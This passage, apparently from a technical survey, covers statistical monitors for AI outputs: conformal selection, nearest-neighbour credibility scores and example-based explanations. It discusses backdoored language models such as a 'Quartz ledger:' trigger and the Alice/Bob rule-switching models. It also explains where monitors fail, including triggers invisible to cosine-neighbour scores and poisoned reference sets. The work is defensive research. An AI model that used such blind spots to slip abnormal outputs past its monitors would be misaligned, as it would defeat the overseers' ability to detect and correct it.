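Several methods from 2024 to 2026 obtain part of the conditional guarantee. One of them, from *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs are close to the new one. Suppose a language model's normal answers usually score about 0.1 on cooking and about 0.5 on tax law. An abnormal cooking answer that scores 0.4 looks ordinary in the pooled calibration set but stands out among the cooking answers. The false alarm guarantee remains exact on average but is approximate within a fixed region of inputs. The approximation improves as the method concentrates on closer calibration cases, which requires more data.

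Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the error rate as a function of the input and limit its overall size. In one version, they average the error rate over a neighbourhood of each input and keep the root mean square of these local rates below a chosen level. The guarantee is exact for any sample size. If the level is 5 per cent, at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods, weighted by how often they occur, can have an error rate of 10 per cent or more, but the user doesn't learn which ones.

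Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, derives a bound that applies to any conformal predictor without modifying it. For any $\delta$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$. If more than a share $\delta$ of inputs had error rates above $\alpha/\delta$, the average error rate would exceed $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 90 per cent of inputs have coverage of at least 50 per cent, but for 95 per cent of inputs the guaranteed coverage is zero. To guarantee 95 per cent coverage for 99 per cent of inputs, $\alpha$ must be 0.0005, and a conformal monitor needs at least 1,999 calibration cases before it can flag anything at that level.

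*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces a single threshold for factual reliability with one that depends on features of the input, and reports better reliability within subgroups. This helps in practice, but the reliability of a subgroup is still an average over many inputs.

Even perfect conditional coverage wouldn't limit how many abnormal outputs the monitor accepts, because the calibration cases are all normal. To get such a limit, the designers have to test a different hypothesis.

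### Testing the hypothesis that the output is bad

A monitor can start from the hypothesis that an output is abnormal and accept the output only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. The simplest way is to calibrate on known abnormal outputs and accept a new output only if it looks more normal than almost all of them. The theorem about p-values then limits the miss rate instead of the false alarm rate, provided that new abnormal outputs are exchangeable with the known ones. Vovk uses the same idea in spam detection, where comparing each message separately with known spam and known legitimate mail controls both kinds of error.

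In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) developed conformal selection, a more general method for choosing good candidates from a large pool. One of their examples is a search for compounds that are active against an HIV target, in a dataset where only 3 per cent of compounds are active. They first tried selecting every compound whose 90 per cent prediction set contained only "active". About 80 per cent of the selected compounds were inactive. Even with 99 per cent prediction sets, more than 35 per cent were inactive. Marginal coverage stayed close to its target throughout, because most of the sets contained both answers and so could not be wrong. The errors were concentrated among the few compounds selected.

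Conformal selection avoids this by controlling the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of bad candidates among those selected. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, adapted it to the outputs of large AI models. "Aligned" in their paper means that an output has whatever property the user wants, such as agreement with an expert's answer. Their procedure has five steps:

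1. Collect prompts for which a reference answer exists, run the model on them and give each output a true quality score $A_i$. An output is bad if $A_i \le c$, for a threshold $c$ chosen beforehand.
2. Use some of these cases to train a predictor that estimates quality without seeing the reference answer.
3. Compute the predicted quality $\hat{A}$ for the remaining cases, which form the calibration set, and for the new outputs.
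4. Give each new output the p-value
$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : A_i \le c \ \text{ and } \ \hat{A}_i \ge \hat{A}_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1},$$
where $n$ is the number of calibration cases.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to these p-values and accept the outputs it selects.

The p-value is based on the number of bad calibration cases whose predicted quality is at least as high as the new output's. If there are 4 such cases among 999 calibration cases, $p$ is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Here, a low p-value is evidence in the output's favour. If the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, the false discovery rate is at most the chosen level $\alpha$, however poor the predictor. A poor predictor only causes the method to accept fewer outputs.

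Gui and colleagues tested this with two language models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. They counted an answer as good if its wording overlapped sufficiently with a reference answer. At a target of 5 per cent, the method accepted about half of the good answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat but almost none from OPT-13B, a weaker model. Accepting answers based on the model's own stated probability of being right led to more errors than intended. They also applied the method to chest X-ray reports, which they compared with radiologists' reports on 14 findings. In both tasks, about 500 labelled examples were enough for the method to work well.

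The guarantee is still an average. If the method accepts 200 answers at a target of 5 per cent, we should expect up to about 10 bad ones among them, and we don't know which they are. The p-value of a single output also means less than it seems to. Jin and Candès prove that

$$P(p \le \alpha \ \text{ and the case is bad}) \le \alpha,$$

but this does not imply that a bad case has at most probability $\alpha$ of getting such a low p-value. In one of their examples, more than 9 per cent of bad cases have a p-value of 0.05 or less. If only 1 per cent of outputs are abnormal, the probability on the left can never exceed 1 per cent, so a threshold of 5 per cent guarantees nothing. To accept any output at a target of one in a million, the method needs a p-value of at most one in a million, and hence at least 999,999 labelled calibration cases. About 10,000 of them would be abnormal.

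Later work has made conformal selection more flexible. *ACS* (2025) lets the user adapt the selection as it proceeds, and finds more good answers than the original method at the same false discovery rate. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) handles answers that arrive one at a time. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) also does this, and adds cases to the calibration set as users learn which outputs were good. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses a related procedure to decide which AI-generated labels people can use without checking.

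Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share of outputs such a system must withhold. If the model's average error rate is $\mu$ and the target for released outputs is $\alpha$, that minimum is $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, even with a perfect score. For example, a model with an error rate of 24 per cent at finding names in news text must withhold at least 15.6 per cent of its outputs to meet a target of 10 per cent. How much more the system withholds depends on the score.

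### The missing labels

All these methods need calibration cases labelled good or bad. A trusted set has no bad cases, so the count in the p-value formula would be zero for every new output. Every output would get the lowest possible p-value, $1/(n+1)$, and with enough trusted examples the monitor would accept them all. The theorem wouldn't apply, because a calibration set with the bad cases removed is not exchangeable with a stream of outputs that still contains them.

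Labels are easy to get when "bad" means a wrong answer and a reference answer exists, but much harder to get when "bad" means the answer came from the wrong process. A reference label would count the picture with both an airplane and a checkerboard as good. To label the process, somebody would have to examine the network's computation, which took Anthropic's researchers a few hours for a short prompt. At three hours per output, labelling a million outputs would take about 1,500 working years.

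Designers can avoid this problem by planting the anomalies themselves. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, the researchers knew which rule each prompt was meant to trigger because they had trained the models to follow it. But a guarantee calibrated on planted anomalies covers only abnormal outputs that are exchangeable with them, and there is little reason to expect outputs from a backdoor someone else planted, or from a strategy the model developed in training, to meet that condition. Such guarantees can fail even for ordinary mistakes. When Kotte calibrated a method on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, the released outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases.

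Conformal selection would be much more useful if researchers had a reliable way to identify mechanisms, even one that took too much work to use on every output. They could use it to label a random sample of real outputs, calibrate an easily computed support score on those labels, and apply the score to the rest. The sample would have to be large enough to include abnormal outputs. If one output in 100,000 is abnormal, a million labelled outputs would contain only about ten.

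## Credibility from nearest neighbours inside the network

A conformal monitor's false alarm guarantee holds for any score, so any information about an output's origin has to come from the score itself. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a score based on the network's representations. At each layer, their method counts how many of the nearest training examples have a different label from the predicted one, and a lower count means stronger support.

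They reasoned that if a network mislabels a picture, some layer must have moved the picture's representation away from the correct class and towards the wrong one. If the network labels a bird "airplane", the picture's neighbours at the last layer will be airplanes, but at earlier layers they may still be birds. Such a conflict between layers would be evidence about how the network reached its answer, which the answer alone can't provide.

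### From neighbours to a p-value

The method has five steps:

1. Run every training example through the trained network, and store its label and its representation at each layer.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the $k$ training examples with the most similar representations. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.
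3. For a candidate label $y$, count the neighbours at each layer that have a different label, and add up the counts. The sum is the nonconformity score.
4. Compute the same score for every calibration case, using its true label. The p-value of $y$ is the share of calibration cases that score at least as high as the new input.
5. Repeat this for every label, and predict the one with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility.

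In symbols, if $N_\lambda(x)$ is the set of neighbours of input $x$ at layer $\lambda$, and $n$ is the number of calibration cases, then

$$\alpha(x,y) = \sum_{\lambda} \#\{i \in N_\lambda(x) : y_i \ne y\}, \qquad p = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge \alpha(x,y)\}}{n}.$$

Suppose the network has three layers, $k = 5$ and the candidate label is "airplane". At the first layer, all five neighbours are airplanes. At each of the second and third layers, four are airplanes and one is a bird. The disagreements are 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 2. If 14 of 20 calibration cases score 2 or more, the p-value is 14/20, or 0.70. For the label "bird", the disagreements are 5, 4 and 4, for a score of 13. If no calibration case scores that high, the p-value is 0. The method then predicts "airplane" with a credibility of 70 per cent and a confidence of 100 per cent.

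No method can justify complete confidence from 20 calibration cases. The paper's formula gives that figure because it omits the extra 1 that counts the new case itself. Including it would make the two p-values 15/21 (0.71) and 1/21 (0.05), and the confidence 95 per cent. The omission also means that the false alarm guarantee doesn't quite hold. With 20 calibration cases and a threshold of 0.05, a monitor could flag up to 2/21 of normal outputs, or 9.5 per cent. With 750 cases the limit is 38/751, about 5.06 per cent, so the omission hardly matters at that size.

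Adding up the counts loses some information relevant to how an output arose. Disagreements of 5, 0 and 0 mean that the picture's nearest neighbours all belong to other classes in the first layer and are all airplanes in the later layers. Disagreements of 2, 2 and 1 suggest a picture that is slightly ambiguous throughout. Both sets add up to 5 and get the same p-value, although only the abrupt change in the first set hints that something unusual happened between layers.

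### The experiments of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). They used 75 neighbours per layer and held out 750 test images from MNIST, 750 from SVHN and 850 from GTSRB for calibration. Replacing the network's prediction with the label that had the highest p-value barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2 to 99.1 per cent on MNIST, from 90.6 to 90.9 on SVHN and from 93.4 to 93.6 on GTSRB.

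They then tested whether credibility fell on images unlike those in training. For comparison, they used softmax confidence, the probability that a network assigns to its top label.

| Trained on | New images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45 degrees | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 15% | 52% |
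| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45 degrees | 18% | 33% |

A network trained only on digits cannot classify a letter correctly, so its scores for letters should be low, and credibility was lower than softmax confidence in all four tests. But the two columns use different scales. Softmax confidence was almost always above 80 per cent on ordinary test images, whereas credibility was low for many of them. To compare the two as detectors, we would need to know how many unfamiliar images each catches at the same false alarm rate, which averages don't show. For example, if every letter had a credibility of 6 per cent, a monitor with a threshold of 5 per cent would accept them all.

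Papernot and McDaniel also tested the method on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify them. One standard attack reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 0.7 per cent, but the neighbour method labelled 94.4 per cent of the same images correctly, because the early layers still placed them among digits of their original class. The method did much worse against another attack, labelling only 16.8 per cent of the digits and 13.6 per cent of the traffic signs correctly. However, most of its wrong answers had low credibility, as the researchers had hoped.

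High credibility also helped the researchers find errors in the data. They searched for test images on which the method contradicted the dataset's label with high credibility. Some of these images were mislabelled, including a handwritten 4 marked as a 9.

### Why credibility is not the chance of being right

Papernot and McDaniel described credibility as "well calibrated". An estimate is calibrated if it matches how often predictions are right, so that 70 per cent of the predictions with an estimate of 70 per cent are correct. To check this, they grouped test images by credibility and plotted the accuracy of each group; perfect calibration would give a straight line. Softmax confidence came closer to this line than credibility did on ordinary test images. They defended credibility by arguing that it uses the whole range of values on harder data, while softmax confidence is nearly always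 high.

However, a p-value isn't supposed to follow that line. If the scores have few ties, the true label gets a p-value of 0.3 or less for about 30 per cent of normal inputs and 0.1 or less for about 10 per cent, however accurate the network is. This spread follows from the definition of a p-value, so it doesn't show that credibility tracks accuracy.

If credibility were calibrated, its mean over the test images would equal the share of correct predictions. But when Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the MNIST version in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, they measured a mean credibility of 66 per cent and an accuracy of 98.83 per cent. The prediction for a digit with a credibility of 20 per cent is probably still correct, but the digit has weaker support than about four in five of the calibration digits.

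Ties probably explain why the mean is well above 50 per cent. About 55 per cent of the test digits had a credibility between 90 and 100 per cent. If all of a digit's neighbours agree, its score is 0, and since every calibration case scores at least 0, its p-value is 1. If 55 per cent of digits had unanimous neighbours and the p-values of the rest were spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, the mean would be about 65 per cent, close to the measured figure. If this explanation is right, the score can't rank more than half of normal digits by their support, and an abnormal output with unanimous neighbours would get the same top value as those digits.

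Sitawarin and Wagner also found that at a credibility threshold of 0.1, accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits fell to 91.15 per cent, while 28 to 43 per cent of adversarial images still passed.

The loss of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy follows from the definition of a p-value. A threshold of 0.1 rejects up to about 10 per cent of normal images, and the network classifies nearly all of those correctly, so the lost accuracy is essentially the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would limit that rate to about 1 per cent, but more adversarial images would then pass. The 28 to 43 per cent is a miss rate, the share of adversarial images that pass, and the definition of a p-value does not limit it.

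### Same neighbours, different mechanism

The score measures whether the training examples closest to the new input, in the network's own representations, have the same label as the output. It is closer to the mechanism than a comparison of the pictures themselves, because the representations are intermediate results of the computation. But a later layer may depend heavily on one number in a representation and not at all on another, and cosine similarity ignores this difference. Two pictures can therefore have the same neighbours even though the network computes their labels in different ways.

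Suppose that one layer of the airplane classifier computes three numbers for each picture: the evidence for wings, for a beak and for a checkerboard. Trusted airplanes have representations near (10, 0, 0) and trusted birds near (0, 10, 0). No trusted picture contains a checkerboard, so their third number is always 0. The output layer then computes two scores and picks the label with the higher one:

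$$\text{airplane} = \text{wings} + 100 \times \text{checkerboard}, \qquad \text{bird} = \text{beak}.$$

| Picture | Representation | Output scores (airplane, bird) | Label | Neighbours at the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain airplane | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0) | Airplane | Airplanes |
| Airplane with a faint checkerboard | (10, 0, 1) | (110, 0) | Airplane | The same airplanes |
| Bird with a faint checkerboard | (0, 10, 1) | (100, 10) | Airplane | Birds |

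The plain airplane gets its label because of the wings. When the checkerboard is present, it supplies 100 of the 110 points, and the label would be "airplane" even without the wings. Yet the two airplane pictures have exactly the same neighbours. To see why, let $x$ be the plain airplane's representation, $r$ a trusted one, and $u$ a vector of length 1 in the checkerboard direction. Adding a checkerboard of strength $c$ gives the similarity

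$$\cos(x + cu,\, r) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + c^2}\;\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The checkerboard adds nothing to the numerator because $r$ has no component in that direction. It increases the denominator by the same factor for every trusted example, so their order stays the same. At the output layer, (10, 0) and (110, 0) point in the same direction, so the neighbours are the same there too. Both pictures get a score of 0 and a p-value of 1.

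The argument works for any strength $c$ and for representations of any length. A signal doesn't affect the choice of neighbours if it lies in a direction along which the trusted examples and the rest of the input have no component. A backdoor trigger could plausibly be such a signal, since normal examples don't contain it. In real networks the directions are rarely so separate, so a trigger would probably change some of the neighbours. But the score changes only if the new neighbours have different labels.

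The method is more likely to work on the bird. Its neighbours at the first layer are birds, so with $k = 5$ all five have labels other than "airplane". Its neighbours at the output layer are all airplanes, so the total score is 5. If normal pictures rarely score that high, the monitor flags the output. Counting labels can therefore catch a trigger whose answer conflicts with the ordinary content of the picture. When the trigger and the content lead to the same answer, the neighbours' labels match that answer regardless of which one produced it.

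This example also assumes that the reference pictures are clean. Papernot and McDaniel used the whole training set as their reference. If an attacker had planted the backdoor by adding pictures with checkerboards to that set, the nearest neighbours of a new picture with a checkerboard could be the attacker's pictures, all labelled "airplane".

A monitor could look at distances as well as labels. If the checkerboard's strength were 10, the airplane would keep the same neighbours, but its similarity to the most typical ones would fall from 1 to 0.71. At the actual strength of 1, the similarity is 0.995, and ordinary variation among airplanes could easily hide the difference.

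### Classifying text with neighbours

Researchers still use neighbour scores in 2026, usually with distances in place of simple counts. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, apply one to language models that sort text into a few classes. Their models, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, have between 4 million and 355 million parameters and are tiny beside a modern chatbot. They search a single layer, since comparing all of them takes a lot of computation and memory. The nonconformity score for a label $y$ is

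$$A(x,y) = \frac{\text{mean distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with label } y}{\text{mean distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with other labels}}.$$

A score below 1 means the text is closer to examples of the candidate class than to those of any other class. The reference examples are training texts that the model classified correctly. Vellore and Jha leave the model's mistakes in the calibration set because removing them would break exchangeability. Early and middle layers often worked better than the last one. With the best settings, the method raised the smallest model's accuracy by up to 4.09 percentage points.

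One of their failures shows that credibility can be high even when most answers are wrong. The smallest model was given yes-or-no questions about a passage, and it answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 whose correct answer was "false". Its accuracy on those questions was 26.8 per cent, but its mean credibility was 57.6 per cent, not far below the 64.5 per cent on questions whose answer was "true". The model represented the two kinds of question so similarly that its wrong answers had plenty of support from neighbours. This support may even have been accurate evidence of how the wrong answers arose, since the model probably produced them in its usual way. Vellore and Jha call the neighbours a check on plausibility and consistency, "not a causal explanation".

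*DANCE* (2026) scores a candidate label by the rank of the nearest neighbour that has that label. If the three nearest neighbours are labelled airplane, airplane and bird, in that order, then "airplane" scores 1 and "bird" scores 3. Calibrating these scores gives prediction sets with the usual coverage guarantee.

### Language models without a fixed set of labels

All these methods need a small set of possible labels, which a chatbot's answers don't have. "Lima", "It's Lima" and "The capital of Peru is Lima" are different outputs with the same meaning, and a long answer will probably match nothing in the trusted set word for word. Counting matching labels would therefore show almost no agreement, even for normal answers. Designers could use another model to classify whether two answers agree, but the support score would then depend on that model too. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction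 for Vision and Language Models* (2026) likewise treats open-ended answers as harder for conformal prediction than classification or multiple choice.

The usual workaround is to drop the labels and measure only how close the new representation is to the trusted ones. One common score, which *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses for images, is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. Without labels, the monitor checks whether the representation is unusual rather than whether similar inputs led to the same output, so a rare but legitimate request can get a bad score.

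Johnston and colleagues included a score of this kind, the local outlier factor, in their experiments with the names Alice and Bob. It compares the density of trusted examples around the new representation with the density around its neighbours. Its mean AUROC was 0.846 for Mistral 7B and 0.762 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it was almost the same, 0.841 and 0.763, on questions where the proper rule and the faulty one give the same answer. The airplane with the checkerboard is such a case, and a count of labels misses it. Distances can therefore carry information that labels lack about the mechanism, although some of the score's success may again come from detecting the names.

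When Llama added numbers, the local outlier factor separated the two rules perfectly. When it judged the sentiment of a text or the population of a city, all the detectors together averaged 0.528 and 0.494 respectively, about chance, even though the model had learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob. A designer who had tested the monitor only on arithmetic would have expected it to work far better on these other tasks than it did.

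Lyons Keenan and colleagues found a similar gap between two backdoors in a small language model. Four detectors that use the model's representations all scored at least 0.94 once the model had thoroughly learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase. The same four scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on the backdoor that responds to software engineers. All four rely on the assumption that abnormal processing moves a representation away from the trusted ones, though not all of them compare neighbours.

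Much of the recent work on language models uses internal representations to detect false answers rather than abnormal mechanisms. *ASK-NN* (2026) applies a nearest-neighbour test to the representations of the words in a prompt and in the response. A marked difference between the two groups suggests that the response departs from the prompt. On most of the datasets and models tested, this method detected invented content better than an earlier statistic did. Because it compares the response only with the prompt, it needs no trusted set, but its score does not show how the response compares with the model's normal behaviour.

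Some false answers look normal inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on what the model associates with a subject from those with no such basis. Detectors that read internal states were significantly worse at catching the first kind. This is to be expected of a monitor that checks how an output arose, since the model may recall a false association by the same mechanism as a fact.

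Representations may also add little to an error detector that already uses other evidence. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) first combined the signals available from a model's output, then added the model's internal states, which raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. The output may be a much poorer substitute for internal states when detecting mechanistic anomalies.

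Neighbour scores can work very well for recognising unusual text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compare each new text with about 40,000 safe prompts. They measure, for instance, whether the text lies within the usual distance between a safe prompt and its neighbours, and how many safe prompts have it in their neighbourhood. A statistical model trained only on safe text combines these measurements into one score. On a benchmark of offensive language, when set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful texts, the method wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones, compared with 75.2 per cent for the best competing method. It can also check a language model's output during generation, adding less than 6 per cent to the running time.

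These representations, however, come from three separate text encoders, not from the model that writes the answers. The score therefore reflects how much a text resembles safe text, whatever process produced it. If the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor replies that the capital of Peru is Quito, such a score gives little reason to flag the reply, because it looks like an ordinary, harmless sentence.

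## Similar past cases as explanations

A monitor can show a new input's neighbours to a person, who decides whether they support the output, instead of turning them into a score. For example, a doctor reading a program's diagnosis might want to see the earlier X-rays that the program treated most like the current patient's. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, describe this strategy as justifying a recommendation with similar past examples. They report that simply showing the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and warn that users may not see why a displayed case is relevant.

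For some programs, such an explanation is accurate by construction. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored examples most similar to a new one and copies their majority label, so those examples decide the answer. Papernot and McDaniel trace the use of cases to explain neural networks to Rich Caruana and co-authors, who suggested in 1999 comparing a network's representation of a new input with its representations of the training data. However, a network computes its answer from its parameters, without looking up any example, so the cases found by this comparison play no direct part in the computation.

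### Networks that compare by design

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tried to close this gap with ProtoPNet, an image classifier that has to compare each picture with stored prototypes, which represent small patches of training pictures. In an example from *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the explanation is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of clay-colored sparrows in the training set.

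The network classifies a picture in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network computes a representation for each region of the picture.
2. For each prototype, ProtoPNet measures the distance $d$ to every region's representation and converts it into a similarity score,
$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$
where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The score is large when $d$ is close to zero and falls towards zero as $d$ grows.
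3. It keeps each prototype's highest score and the region where that score occurred.
4. It adds up the scores with a set of weights for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total.

Before training ends, the algorithm moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species, so the network can always display a real patch. Chen and colleagues found that the network was about as accurate as a comparable one without prototypes.

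The similarity scores therefore do determine the answer. But the network calculates each score from two vectors, which are themselves computed by an ordinary network with no explanation of its own. A person sees only the two patches of the picture, and these can score highly for a reason that isn't visible in either.

### What a displayed case is evidence for

Suppose a monitor displays a vetted picture of an airplane beside the new one. Someone might take this as evidence for any of three statements:

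- The trusted set contains a similar picture with the label "airplane".
- The network represents the two pictures alike.
- The earlier picture, or something it shares with the new one, such as wings, is the reason the network answered "airplane".

Searching the trusted set can establish that a similar picture exists, and comparing representations can establish that the network represents the two pictures alike. Only the claim about why the network gave its answer concerns the mechanism. Testing that claim requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes, for example by editing the wings out of the new picture or retraining the network without the earlier one.

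Researchers make a related distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg and, like them, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. It also argues for checks that an explanation method could not have adapted to during its own training.

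### The football and the basketball players

An example from Papernot and McDaniel shows the difference between finding similar cases and testing a reason. A widely used image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited this mistake as a sign of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten training pictures of basketball whose representations were closest to the photograph's. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. They conjectured that the ball might be important. When they cropped it out, the prediction changed to "racket".

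The neighbours alone could not have shown why the model predicted basketball. The search covered only pictures with the predicted label, so it would return basketball pictures whatever had produced that label. The neighbours were useful because they shared other features with the photograph, such as a ball in the air, a raised arm, white clothing or dark skin. Each of these features might have produced the label, and cropping the photograph tested one of them.

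The result is good evidence that something in the removed area mattered. Obama's skin colour was the same in both versions, so it can't have been enough to produce "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that it may still have contributed. Cropping also changes the framing, so painting over the ball would have been a cleaner test. The neighbours for "racket" were all white tennis players on green lawns, which suggests testing the background next.

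None of these edits would show whether the ten basketball pictures had taught the network to respond to a ball this way. Influence functions are meant to address that question by estimating how training examples affect the parameters.

### Testing prototype networks

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They added imperceptible noise to pictures of birds, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, to try to move a prototype's best match to a different part of the picture. In one example, the noise made a prototype of a bird's head match the new bird's stomach better than it had matched the head, although the network still identified the species correctly. They tried this on 200 pictures, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. At least one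 match moved in 99.5 per cent of the pictures for one network and 93.0 per cent for another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these figures to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Their other experiment used heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks on a picture, instead of carefully designed noise. They compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species. One network then identified 80.2 per cent of test birds correctly when the test pictures had the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8 per cent when none of them did. Two other networks also lost more than 30 percentage points. The networks had learned to use the compression marks to tell species apart, yet their explanations still showed heads and wings.

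A reviewer comparing two compressed pictures of birds' heads would probably have approved the match because the heads looked alike, but the network's score depended heavily on compression marks that the reviewer could hardly see. The airplane with the checkerboard posed the same problem, except that here the reference cases also contained the shortcut. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training pictures at random across all species, the marks no longer helped to identify a species, and accuracy was about the same on both test sets.

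In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) produced a more extreme mismatch by replacing a bird classifier's prototypes with patches from pictures of cars. The classifier identified birds with 85 per cent accuracy while its explanations compared them with parts of cars. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the displayed cases make sense to a person.

A more direct test is to remove the parts that an explanation displays. *Beyond Patches* (2025) removes the three parts ranked as most important to the network's decision and measures how far accuracy falls. On birds, a baseline network's accuracy fell by only 4.9 per cent, so the network usually did not need those parts. Adding a component that extracts a small number of distinct concepts increased the drop to 55.6 per cent and had little effect on accuracy when no parts were removed.

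A small drop in accuracy may have a harmless cause, since the network can sometimes identify a bird by its wings after its head is removed. A large drop shows that the displayed part matters, but not which of its properties the network uses. If the network relied on compression marks in the patch around a bird's head, removing that patch would also reduce accuracy.

### Testing similarity scores

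Most networks have no prototypes, so their users need a separate way to choose which training examples to display. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 methods of scoring how relevant a training example is to an output, using six datasets of images, text and tables. It set three minimal tests that a good method must pass.

The model randomisation test replaces the trained network with one whose parameters are random. If a score ranks the training examples in much the same order for both networks, it can't be explaining what the trained one does. The identical class test requires the top-ranked example to have the label that the network predicted. The identical subclass test merges the original classes into two random groups and trains the network to tell only the groups apart. It then requires the top-ranked example to come from the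 same original class as the new input. For example, the top-ranked example for a cat can't be a frog, even if both are in the same group.

| Relevance score | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the inputs | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine similarity of last-layer representations | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity of all layers' representations together | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
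| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

The gradient of an example is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most increase the network's error on that example. Hanawa and colleagues recommend comparing gradients, which worked best overall. Comparing inputs often finds an example of the right class, but it always fails the randomisation test because it ignores the network.

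Hanawa and colleagues count only the randomisation test as a test of faithfulness. It is a weak test, because passing it shows only that a score depends somehow on the trained parameters. The other two tests concern plausibility, and the identical class test can reward a misleading explanation. If a checkerboard makes the network label a bird "airplane", the test requires the top-ranked example to be an airplane, which makes the wrong output look well supported.

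Some newer measures have the same limitation. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), which proposes a framework for evaluating prototype methods, measures fidelity by whether the model gives the same output for a case and its prototype. A plain airplane paired with an airplane with a checkerboard would pass. The framework also requires that two models receive the same explanations if they give the same outputs for all inputs. This is reasonable for explaining behaviour, but it rules out explanations that could distinguish a model that memorised its answers from one that worked them out.

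### Whether examples help people catch mistakes

A person who looks at the cases might still notice problems that these measures miss. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, randomly assigning 274 people to four groups. Each participant identified the birds in 12 pictures, saw an AI's suggestion for each and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other three groups also saw highlighted features, the two most similar training pictures, or both.

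| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.8% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 83.7% | 33.1% | 65.5% |
| Similar pictures | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Both | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar pictures followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their final accuracy was no better. Results varied widely within each group, so the exact differences are uncertain. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any of the explanations improved people's reliance on the AI, and found that examples were associated with greater reliance on wrong suggestions. Examples did seem to help people predict what the AI would suggest, which is a different skill from judging whether the suggestion is right.

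Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 950 people. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations judged 73.2 per cent of its correct predictions to be correct, but also 53.6 per cent of its wrong ones. If these participants served as a monitor, their approval would reduce the odds that a prediction was wrong by only about 27 per cent. No group worked without explanations, so the results can't show that the examples raised trust. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that participants did not see the similarity scores, so they could not follow how the network classifies a picture.

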